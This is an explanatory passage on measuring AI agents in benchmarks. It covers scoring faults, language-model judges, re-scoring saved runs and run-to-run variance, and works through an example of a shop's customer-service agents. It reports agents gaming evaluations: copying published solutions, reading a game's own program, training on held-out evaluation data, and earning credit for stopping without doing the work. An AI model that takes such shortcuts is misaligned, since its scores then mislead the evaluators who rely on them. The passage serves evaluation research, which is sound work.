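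Even when an agent does use a shortcut, the record shows what it did but not why. Searching the web and reusing earlier results are normal ways to work, and many of the shortcuts in the audit broke no explicit rule. Calling such a run cheating would require evidence that the agent was told not to use the shortcut or recognised that it defeated the purpose of the task.

Shao and colleagues measure the size of the distortion as a gap:

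G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The empty summary has an S_exploit of 1. Re-scoring it with the validity check applied gives an S_intended of 0, so G is 1.00. A saved run is enough for this calculation because the agent's behaviour stays fixed and only the scoring changes.

It is harder to measure how much a shortcut the agent used affected its score, because the record does not show what the agent would have done without it. Measuring that requires a new run with the shortcut closed, or some other fair comparison, and one new run may not be enough. Wu discarded a perfect score after finding that the agent had read the game's own program, and a clean rerun scored 46.91. But another of Wu's configurations scored 47.6 on one game and then 100.0 when simply rerun, so chance could account for much of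 a 53-point gap between two runs.

The full audit covers 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison score in only five cases, where G was 0.447, 0.621, 0.835, 0.859 and 1.00. These figures show how badly a score can mislead, but not the average distortion, because a shortcut was already known to matter in all five cases.

The rates of positive findings run from 0 to 67.0 percent, but they do not measure how common such faults are across benchmarks. The two highest rates count different things. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, 331 of the 494 successful trajectories (out of 960 attempts) had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, 24 of 36 tasks had a shortcut, including some that the agent solved honestly.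 Five other groups of trajectories consisted of runs that already looked suspicious. Even a fair estimate for one benchmark would not apply to another.

The evidence suggests that faults in scoring are much rarer than leaked answers. In the audits that traced every misleading score to its source, 303 of 352 came from answers that the agent could find, and only six came from the evaluation pipeline, which includes the scoring code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* likewise found that only one of its nine benchmarks had scoring code that checked only the form of a result or the agent's own report of success. Where such a fault exists, though, it may affect every task of a certain kind.

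Automatic audits also make mistakes. Shao and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. It caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest solutions (the other three trajectories fitted neither category). So 29 of its 31 flags were right, a precision of 94 percent. Precision was this high largely because copying was so common in the sample. If only one trajectory in ten involved copying and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the flags would be right. In an extreme case, all 34 flags from Peng and colleagues' automatic check for fabricated results were false. Someone should therefore read a flagged trajectory before the evaluator changes its score.

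A clean audit covers only the faults it checks for and the events that the software recorded. The planning tool that Wu supplied to the agents crashed every time they called it. The agents wrote their own replacements, so the scores stayed high, the logs stayed consistent, and none of the integrity checks detected the fault. Wu now tests every tool directly before a release.

### When a language model does the scoring

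Many tasks, such as writing a summary or answering an open question, have no final state that a program can check. Evaluators often use a language model as a judge for these tasks. The judge scores the record against a set of criteria, but it may give the same record a different score the next time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Different judge models agreed with one another 76 percent of the time.

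A wrong verdict still proves that a judge can make mistakes, but a correct verdict no longer rules out a fault. Suppose a judge gives credit to an empty answer one time in five. A single test with a do-nothing agent will miss the fault 80 percent of the time, and ten tests on the same task will all miss it about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The evaluator therefore has to score each record several times and report how often the judge gave credit. A saved run is well suited to this because the trajectory stays the same from one scoring to the next, so any change in the score comes from the judge. The evaluator should also save the judge's prompt, settings, model version and raw replies.

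Repeated scoring does not correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two judge models score each response three times and measures their consistency separately from their agreement with people. Zhu and colleagues describe one such mistake in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The agent was asked how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the judge accepted it. The judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

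Ordinary code can catch some of these errors. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports that in pilot experiments its judge gave points for empty outputs and for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. Fixed rules were added to flag such cases and send them to a second judge from a different model family, along with the full trajectory and the first judge's reasons. If the second judge finds no support for the score, the score becomes zero. The procedure removes undeserved credit but does not restore points that the first judge wrongly withheld.

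A second model cannot replace human labels, however. For part of DMAIC-Bench, Peng and colleagues had experts and three language models read the agents' reports and judge whether each one relied on invalid evidence. The models' labels matched the experts' only moderately well, and the share of reports labelled as relying on invalid evidence differed from model to model, so Peng and colleagues used the experts' figures.

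## Re-scoring the saved run and seeing whether the order changes

Once the shop has repaired its scoring code, it can run the old and new versions over the same 160 trajectories and compare the two tables. No agent acts again, so the prompts, the tools, the customers and the luck are the same in both. If s_old and s_new are the two versions of the code and t₁ to t_n are one agent's saved trajectories, that agent's score changes by

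Δ = (1/n) × Σ [s_new(tᵢ) − s_old(tᵢ)]

A term in this sum is zero unless the repair changed the verdict on that trajectory. If the code is deterministic, Δ needs no error bars, because it describes only these trajectories. The gap between two agents changes by the difference between their Δs. A repair that lowers every agent's score by ten tasks does not change the order, but if an agent leads by three tasks and the repair lowers only its score by four, that agent falls behind.

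The old code should first reproduce the old table. If it doesn't, something besides the repair is different, such as a changed library or a missing file, and Δ will include that effect too. Zhao and Lin (2026) reproduced all 20,022 archived scores from *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of whether office agents respect permissions, before applying a new scorer.

### The shop's corrected table

The shop's repair has two parts, the database comparison for exchanges and the stricter check on refusals. None of the 40 customers asks for an exchange that the policy forbids, so neither part can add credit. The shop applies them one after the other:

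| Agent | Original code | Exchanges repaired | Refusals repaired too | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 26 | 20 | 50.0% |
| B | 23 | 22 | 22 | 55.0% |
| C | 22 | 22 | 20 | 50.0% |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 | 37.5% |

When the scoring of exchanges is corrected, B loses credit for a kettle exchange that never took place. Correcting the scoring of refusals removes six tasks from A's total and two from C's. In each of those eight conversations, the customer wanted something forbidden, and the agent stopped without checking the order or explaining anything. With both corrections, A goes from leading B by three tasks to trailing by two.

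The shop can now be certain that A came first in this run only because the scoring code gave credit for doing nothing. Re-scoring doesn't show that B is the best agent, since B leads by two tasks out of 40. The calculation that earlier gave A a 75 percent chance of having a higher success rate than B now gives B a 67 percent chance of having the higher rate.

The middle column shows the risk of stopping partway through the corrections. If the shop had stopped after repairing exchanges, A's lead over B would have grown from three tasks to four, and the table would have looked more trustworthy because someone had just corrected it.

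### Half the conversations never reached the grader

Re-scoring removed a 13-point gap on a public leaderboard. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built, includes results for nine models in two different harnesses on τ-bench's airline tasks. Tool-Calling is specific to this benchmark, and Generalist is for tasks of any kind. In the original scoring, the nine models together scored 13 points lower with Generalist on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, which would suggest that a general-purpose harness reduces accuracy.

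In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu traces the gap to the grader, without running an agent or calling a model. τ-bench's grader starts only after the simulated customer sends a stop marker or the conversation is transferred to a human. Generalist often sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the marker, so the grader never starts and the recorded score stays at zero. The grader ran in 98 percent of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51 percent of Generalist's.

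Liu took the agents' tool calls from the logs, replayed them in a copy of the airline environment and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two tied. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but mostly by a few points. Of the 351 pairs among the 27 individual runs, 48 changed order.

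Most of Generalist's gain comes from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database. An agent earns credit on these tasks if the database is unchanged, even if it did nothing. Tool-Calling was already receiving this credit, so grading both harnesses the same way makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make either score correct. The stronger evidence comes from tasks that require a change to the database, where an agent that does nothing earns no credit. Generalist's score on those tasks rises from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly credited conversations, the agent's own calls include the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded solved tasks as failures.

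HAL's costs were also wrong. Its software logged some model calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's program inside it, and then added the two counts. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the true figure was $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it distorted cost comparisons between agents.

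Liu reported these faults, along with one in the saved action lists, on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the HAL team had reproduced all three on its own archive and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, the Generalist scores are a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and some costs are too high. The response was quick and candid, but as of November 3 the archived records were unchanged and the team had not recalculated the costs. Anyone who had already copied a number or downloaded a trajectory would not see the notes.

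### When the record or the re-scoring is wrong

The fault in the action lists matters to anyone who plans to re-score a saved run. τ-bench's grader computes the correct final database by running the reference solution in the same environment object that the agent used. The environment adds those steps to its list of actions, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record shows a complete, correct sequence.

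Re-scoring records that still contain the grader's actions would give agents credit for the grader's work. On tasks whose reference solution has at least two steps, replaying the stored actions reproduced the original score in 70 percent of records, and in 92 percent after Liu removed the grader's actions. Liu first looked for those actions only at the end of each record, which missed 73 Generalist conversations where they appeared in the middle, and later published a correction.

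New scoring code can also misread an old file. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has a command for re-scoring old trajectories, and Liu tried it on files from three of its domains. The results differed widely:

- In banking, the developers had announced the changes in advance. No success became a failure, but 4 of 136 pairs on the leaderboard changed order, and one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
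- In the airline domain, the developers had revised the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without warning that old and new scores were not comparable. The new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction.
- In telecom, the command failed to recognise the name of one type of agent and rebuilt the environment without tools that the agent had used. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed a warning for each failed call, then an ordinary-looking score.

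A companion telecom file whose agent name the command did recognise kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause. Reproducing the old table with the old code wouldn't have caught this error, because the old code was fine. Reading a sample of the changed verdicts is a useful further check that the repair explains each one. When a score falls by 82 points, someone should read the trajectories before putting the score in a table.

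### A large fault can have a small effect on the order

DEPUTYBENCH gives agents office requests, such as approving a payment or sharing a customer's record. Most come in pairs, one permitted and one forbidden. Zhao and Lin's original scorer lacked a check for harmful actions in 121 of the 188 permitted versions. They tested a repaired scorer on 284 trajectories that a language-model agent had written to expose weaknesses. The agent revising the code could not see these trajectories. The original scorer judged 178 of them correctly, and the repaired one 266.

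That is a big improvement, from 63 to 94 percent. Yet when Zhao and Lin re-scored their 20,022 archived runs, the repair changed only 86 verdicts on harm and one on completion. Twelve models had taken part in the main benchmark, and their order on safety stayed the same. On a stricter measure, which requires an agent to refuse the forbidden request and complete the permitted one, two neighbours swapped places after differing by 0.003. (The starting point for both comparisons was the original scorer with seven runs already corrected.)

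The invented trajectories show how many kinds of mistake the code could make, and the archived runs show how often real agents triggered them. An evaluator who finds an alarming fault in the code therefore still has to re-score the run to learn whether the fault affects the table.

The effect on the scores doesn't predict the effect on the order either. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found that the scorer for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. Fixing this and a smaller fault in how it handled zeros raised three models from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91. The model that had led by one answer fell to last, though only four answers behind the new leader. In another tax benchmark, correcting 27 of 300 reference answers cut the gap between two models from 14 answers to 4 but didn't change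 their order.

More accurate scores can make a comparison less accurate. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge saved web tasks by two agents, one built on Claude and one on Qwen. In one setting, the judge's scores were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude. These errors nearly cancelled, so the estimate of Claude's lead was off by only 0.67 points. A statistical correction brought both scores closer to the truth, but Qwen's was still 1.52 points too low and Claude's was now 5.37 too high, so the error in the lead grew to 6.89 points. The shop's half-finished repair similarly made the comparison worse by removing B's undeserved credit and leaving A's in place.

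Anyone who repairs scoring code after seeing the results can unintentionally look hardest for the faults that hurt a favoured agent. *MagTrace* (2026), which tests the extraction of facts about magnetic materials from research papers, fixed its scorer dozens of times after the researchers had read the answers. It applied each fix to every condition and reports that the scorer ranked the conditions in the same order without any of the fixes. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) used a stricter safeguard by settling on the new scoring rules before re-scoring anything.

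### Changing a rule that nobody broke

Nobody would defend giving credit for an exchange that didn't happen. Other scoring rules are matters of judgement, and re-scoring can show how much the order depends on them. SWE-fficiency, for example, asks coding agents to make working software faster. As OpenHands (2026) explains, pass or fail is a poor measure here because the code is already correct at the start. The benchmark instead divides the agent's speedup on each task by the speedup that a human expert achieved. It then combines these ratios, written SR, over N tasks:

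score = N / Σ [1 / max(SR, 0.001)]

This is a harmonic mean, which gives low values a lot of weight. A task adds 1 to the sum in the denominator if the agent matches the expert, and 1,000 if the agent's ratio is at or below the floor of 0.001. An agent that matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hits the floor on the last scores 498 / 1,497, or 0.33. It ranks below an agent that achieves half the expert's speedup on every task, which scores 0.50.

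Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, kept the released results of eight agents fixed and raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. In the example above, the agent with one disaster would now score 0.998 and the steady one would still score 0.50. Six of the eight real agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and the one built on GPT-5 from second to fifth. Under the original rule, each agent's ten worst tasks had made up 58.5 to 82.8 percent of the weight in its score.

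Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe slowdowns, and they don't argue that 0.5 is the correct floor. Someone who can't tolerate a single disastrous edit might prefer the original order. But their result shows that neither order is the definitive ranking of the agents, because the same outputs support both.

Re-scoring a run also requires deciding how to count missing answers. In a benchmark of questions about policy documents, the official scorer leaves out any question for which it has no answer on file. Xiao and Cai's three models each attempted 285 questions, but some replies were in an invalid format and never reached the file. Gemma 4 had 53 missing answers and scored 58.0 percent on the rest, almost level with Haiku 5.5, which had none missing and scored 58.6 percent. Counting missing answers as zero lowered Gemma 4's score to 47.2 percent and moved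 it below GPT-6 Luna. Whether an invalid reply should count as wrong depends on what the score is for, but readers need to know how many there were. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

### Behaviour that the saved run cannot supply

The corrected table doesn't show how the agents would have behaved under the corrected rule. Finding that out would require a new run. A's supplier may have tuned its prompt against the shop's old code, under which stopping early on a forbidden request carried no penalty. Given the new rule, the supplier might add one line telling A to check the order and explain each refusal. A might then regain all six tasks and return to 26, or the extra line might make it refuse requests that it used to handle well.

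The same problem arises when a harness stops an agent early. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* re-scored 115,200 trajectories from two sets of reading questions, giving credit for correct answers in the wrong format. With the first of its four harnesses, about 89 percent of the recorded failures on one set contained a correct answer. But two of the harnesses end the run at the first invalid action, and the paper notes that re-scoring cannot recover what the agent would have done next.

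A correction to the task always requires new runs. Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections by whether they change what the model saw. An evaluator can re-score the old responses under a corrected answer key or scorer if the policy, the question and the facts of the case stay the same. If the correction restores a missing rule to the prompt, the model must be run again with that rule. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the faults included time and memory limits too tight for a valid solution to finish. A trajectory that stopped at such a limit has no ending to score, so the developers compared agents' accuracy on the two versions. One agent gained 12.1 percent, but a difference between separate runs reflects chance as well as the repairs.

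HAL's airline page lists one run per row, so even a perfect correction of the grader could not show whether the same agents would finish in the same order again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight coding agents three times on the same tasks. The first, second and last places held, but the agents in third and fourth swapped, as did some of those in fifth to seventh. After re-scoring, B leads A by two tasks, but the shop does not yet have a second run to compare that lead with.

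## Measuring how much identical runs differ

Suppose the shop ran its four agents again tomorrow on the same 40 tasks, with the same settings and the corrected scoring code. The scores would probably change, and what B's two-task lead over A is worth depends on how much. Evaluators measure this with the standard deviation of a configuration's score over repeated runs, written s below. Given n runs with scores x₁ to x_n and average x̄, the estimate is

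s = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

With a single run, the score equals its own average and n − 1 is zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

The 40 separate results do at least put a ceiling on s. If an agent has a chance pᵢ of solving task i, and its attempts at different tasks don't affect one another, then over N tasks

s = √[ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ] / N

A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the sum, and a task that it solves half the time adds 0.25, the maximum. B got credit for 22 of the 40 tasks. If it would solve the same 22 every time, s is zero, but if it has a 55 percent chance of solving each of the 40, s is 7.9 percentage points. One run can look the same in both cases, so the shop knows only that s is between 0 and about 8 points, a range that includes B's 5-point lead over A.

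### Why the same settings give different runs

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random, favouring high scores, and the temperature setting controls how strongly. At temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, runs usually differ, because the scores themselves change slightly from run to run.

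Identical runs can differ because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and the chip adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The effect is tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the chip does nothing random. The same batch may give the same result every time, but users can't control which batch their requests land in. A blog post by Willison quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who consider varying load, which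 changes the batch size, the main reason almost all hosted models give inconsistent answers.

Identical requests can produce different outputs even when they are sent one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs from requests sent this way matched token for token with caching off, but differed with it on. Caching reuses the computation for the start of an earlier prompt, which changes how many tokens the model processes at once.

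Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, down from 61.5 percent in an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do this themselves, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do it.

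Even a perfectly repeatable model can act differently between runs if its environment returns different output. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, ran two configurations with the same coding model at temperature 0. They differed only in the feedback the agent received after failing a first attempt, yet 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5 percent) succeeded in one run and failed in the other. The logs contained several causes. Sometimes a web server had not finished starting when the agent contacted it, so the agent got an error and tried to fix a problem that didn't exist. Sometimes a command hit its 60-second limit in only one run, or a directory listing came back in a different order and the agent edited a different file first. Chance may not explain all of the 11.5 percent, because each project's tasks build on one another and better feedback on one task could affect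 the next. But results also changed in projects where neither configuration gave the extra feedback, and one project fell from 50 percent to 0.

Small differences like these grow over the rest of the trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. In two runs at temperature 0, an agent wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file that it assumed was the right one and inserted new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

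### What temperature 0 does change

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays when runs diverge. For one model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and by token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first few percent of the trajectory. Scores were no steadier at temperature 0. In six comparisons with a model's recommended temperature, s was never lower at temperature 0 and was higher in four, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of s and the increases may be due to chance. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each configuration 30 times and also found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

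Identical runs sometimes differ very little. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents three simple tools for looking things up in a fixed collection of documents. At temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of nearly every question. At temperature 0.7, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 different sequences per question, respectively. The test covered only 20 questions, but the result makes sense because short tasks and tools that always return the same thing give runs fewer chances to diverge.

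Setting the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable can also change what they measure. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at 0.

### Ten runs of 500 tasks

Those figures come from the largest of these experiments, in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations (three models, two harnesses and two temperatures) ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's lowest and highest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, someone who ran the model Qwen3-32B once in one of the harnesses could have reported anything from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. The values of s ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If an agent scores two points higher in one run with a new method than in one run without it, the difference is therefore hard to distinguish from luck.

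The average also doesn't show how success is distributed across tasks. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt on average (pass@1), 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). It therefore solved about 37 percent of tasks in some attempts but not others, and about 47 percent in none. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of being solved in each attempt, pass@5 would be 88 percent and pass^5 would be 0.5 percent.

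The tasks in the middle group produce the run-to-run variation. *AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern in five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, two agents succeeded in only 70 percent of later attempts when the first attempt had succeeded, and in 6 percent when it had failed. A list of the tasks an agent solved in one run is therefore a poor guide to which tasks it solves reliably.

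All three models in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues are open-weight and well below the frontier of late 2026. Stronger models are not obviously more consistent from run to run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 programming tasks with partial credit. Their error bars imply an s of 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7. Opus leads on pass@5 because it earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra leads on pass^5, with full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. One run per task is not enough to estimate either measure.

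The lowest of those values of s, 0.5 points for Claude Fable 5.1, is probably too low. The model's score on a single task typically varied by 16.9 points between runs, more than any other model's. That much variation, averaged over 100 independent tasks, implies an s of at least 1.7 points. Five totals can be close together by chance, so an s estimated from a handful of runs is itself uncertain.

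If tasks are independent, s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 tasks with the same mix of reliable and unreliable ones as the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, s would be about √(500/40), or 3.5, times as large, which is 5.3 points instead of 1.5. Customer service may have a different mix, so 5.3 is only a rough guess for the shop, but any estimate of s has to come from outside the shop's own run.

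### Fifty-two runs of one job

A team that gives an agent a single job cannot average results over tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents repeat one machine-learning job hundreds of times to measure how much results vary in that case. Each agent receives a working program that predicts, from facts such as the airline, route and departure time, whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It may run 40 experiments to improve the program. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on one million flights the agent never sees. Guessing scores 0.5 and the original program scores 0.7148.

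Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings. Measurement error explains little of the variation within a pairing, since the choice of test flights contributes about 0.0005 and retraining the same program about 0.0002.

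Three runs of each pairing, a common compromise, were not enough to separate the agents reliably. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs of one pairing with every set of three runs of another on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons. Reliable separation would have taken about 39 runs of each pairing on one model and 113 on another. These numbers are probably too low, because they are based on the widest gap observed on each model, and the widest of several noisy gaps tends to be wider than the true gap.

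The experiment could detect a larger difference. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger model GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, seven times the standard error. Yet the smaller model did better in 28 percent of comparisons between one run of each. The gain was 0.0152 with the agent pi and less than half that with the other two agents.

Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the job's rules about data. Five trained on a file of labelled flights that the rules reserved for evaluation. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Excluding these ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the differences between the pairings' averages.

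A team that makes three attempts, rejects any that break the rules and keeps the program with the best score on the evaluation file will, in the median case, score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. Ten attempts gain 0.0136, though the advantage was smaller on flights from a later year. The team can easily find the best of three programs because a large file of flights measures each one almost exactly. Three attempts are still too few to estimate the agent's average well, because that average covers every attempt it might make. More variation between attempts gives the team a wider choice of programs but makes the average harder to estimate.

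### The chance that one run reverses the order

If s is known, the risk of a wrong order follows from it. Let A's true average be d points above B's, where "true" means over endless runs of the same tasks. Suppose both agents have the same s and their scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the second assumption, and 11 of their 12 groups of runs were consistent with it. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then averages d. The variances of the two runs add up to 2s², so the difference has a standard deviation of s√2. The order reverses when the difference falls below zero, which has a probability of

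P(wrong order) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With s = 1.5 and d = 2 points, the result is Φ(−0.94), or 17 percent. If the agents have different standard deviations, √(s_A² + s_B²) replaces s√2.

Averaging n runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to s√(2/n). By the usual 5 percent standard, an evaluator reports a difference if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. To clear that bar 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it:

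d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per agent, or per arm, as statisticians say:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. With an s of 1.5 points, the two formulas give:

| True gap | Chance that one run of each reverses the order | Runs per agent for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% | 36 |
| 2 points | 17% | 9 |
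| 3 points | 8% | 4 |
| 6 points | 0.2% | 1 |

The small numbers in the last column are slightly too low if the evaluator has to estimate s from the same runs.

The first formula matches results from real runs. The upgrade to GLM-5.3 made a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. The formula gives a 27 percent chance of reversal for a gap of that size, and the observed rate was 28 percent. Potatmitis and colleagues compared two strategies for prompting a model to reason through questions, and the better one won 77 percent of individual runs. Under the formula, that corresponds to a true gap of about one standard deviation.

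When more than two agents are ranked, more pairs can swap places. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions, then simulated 10,000 single-run evaluations by drawing one of the ten runs at random for each model and question. In 29.3 percent of the simulations, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. The overall accuracies were 81.5, 79.6, 73.7 and 72.2 percent, so the top two models were close, as were the bottom two. If s were about 1.2 points, swaps within those two pairs would be enough to produce that error rate, and a model would almost never cross the 5.9-point gap between the pairs. A random guess at the order of four models is wrong 96 percent of the time, so a single run was still informative, mostly because it separated the better pair from the worse one.

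When a language model acts as judge, part of s comes from the scoring. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for automatically improving agents, splits the variance of a result into τ² + σ²/M, where τ² is the variance from the run, σ² is the variance from a single evaluation of the run's output, and M is the number of evaluations. Re-scoring saved trajectories many times can bring σ²/M close to zero, but averaging out τ² requires new runs.

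### When one run is enough

By the second formula, one run of each agent gives 80 percent power to detect a true gap of about four times s. Once the runs are done, the evaluator compares the observed gap with 1.96 × s√2, or about 2.8 times s. Both calculations need an estimate of s from other data, ideally repeated runs of a similar agent on the same tasks with the same scoring code.

On the tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20.8 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, and no measured s was above 2.2, so a single run would have ranked them correctly. Opus led GPT-6 Astra by only 3.6 points. If that is the true gap, one run of each would reverse their order about 10 percent of the time, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty.

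Comparing an agent with a fixed number takes less evidence than comparing two agents, because only one side varies. All 302 runs that followed the rules on the flight-delay job beat the original program, so almost any one of them would have shown that the agents could improve it.

When s is large, a single run can make an agent that does well on average look weak. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run simulated businesses, differences between runs of the same model made up 35 percent of the variation in final scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average over ten runs but ended one of them with less money than it started with.

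For the shop, the borrowed s of 5.3 points gives a threshold of about 15 points. B's 5-point lead over A is well below that. Even if B were truly 5 points better, a second run would put A ahead about a quarter of the time, and confirming the lead would take 18 runs of each agent. B's 17.5-point lead over D exceeds the threshold, provided the shop had planned to compare those two. If it picked the widest of the six possible gaps after seeing the table, a standard correction raises the threshold to about 20 points, which is more than the lead. If s is instead set to its ceiling of 7.9 points, no gap in the table exceeds the threshold.

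## Allowing for the choice of tasks and environment

Eighteen runs of each agent would give the shop a fair idea of whether B beats A on these 40 tasks. But the shop mainly wants to know which agent will serve next month's customers better, and the agents' suppliers would like to make claims about other shops too. For either purpose, the 40 tasks are a sample of the tasks someone could have written, and the shop is a sample of one from the environments the agents might work in. The agents might rank differently on another sample, even if each agent behaved identically in every run.

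*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the two questions separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. They need different error bars. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is about 7.5 points for agent A's original 26 out of 40. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. If A solves the same 26 tasks every time, its benchmark accuracy has no error, yet a new list of 40 tasks could easily move its score by seven or eight points. Two models can therefore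 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST notes that this may be true of some pairs in its own data on 22 language models.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of one agent's average score when it attempts M tasks N times each:

variance = (τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true chance of success varies from task to task, and v is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts shrink v/N towards zero but don't change τ², so only more tasks can reduce its contribution.

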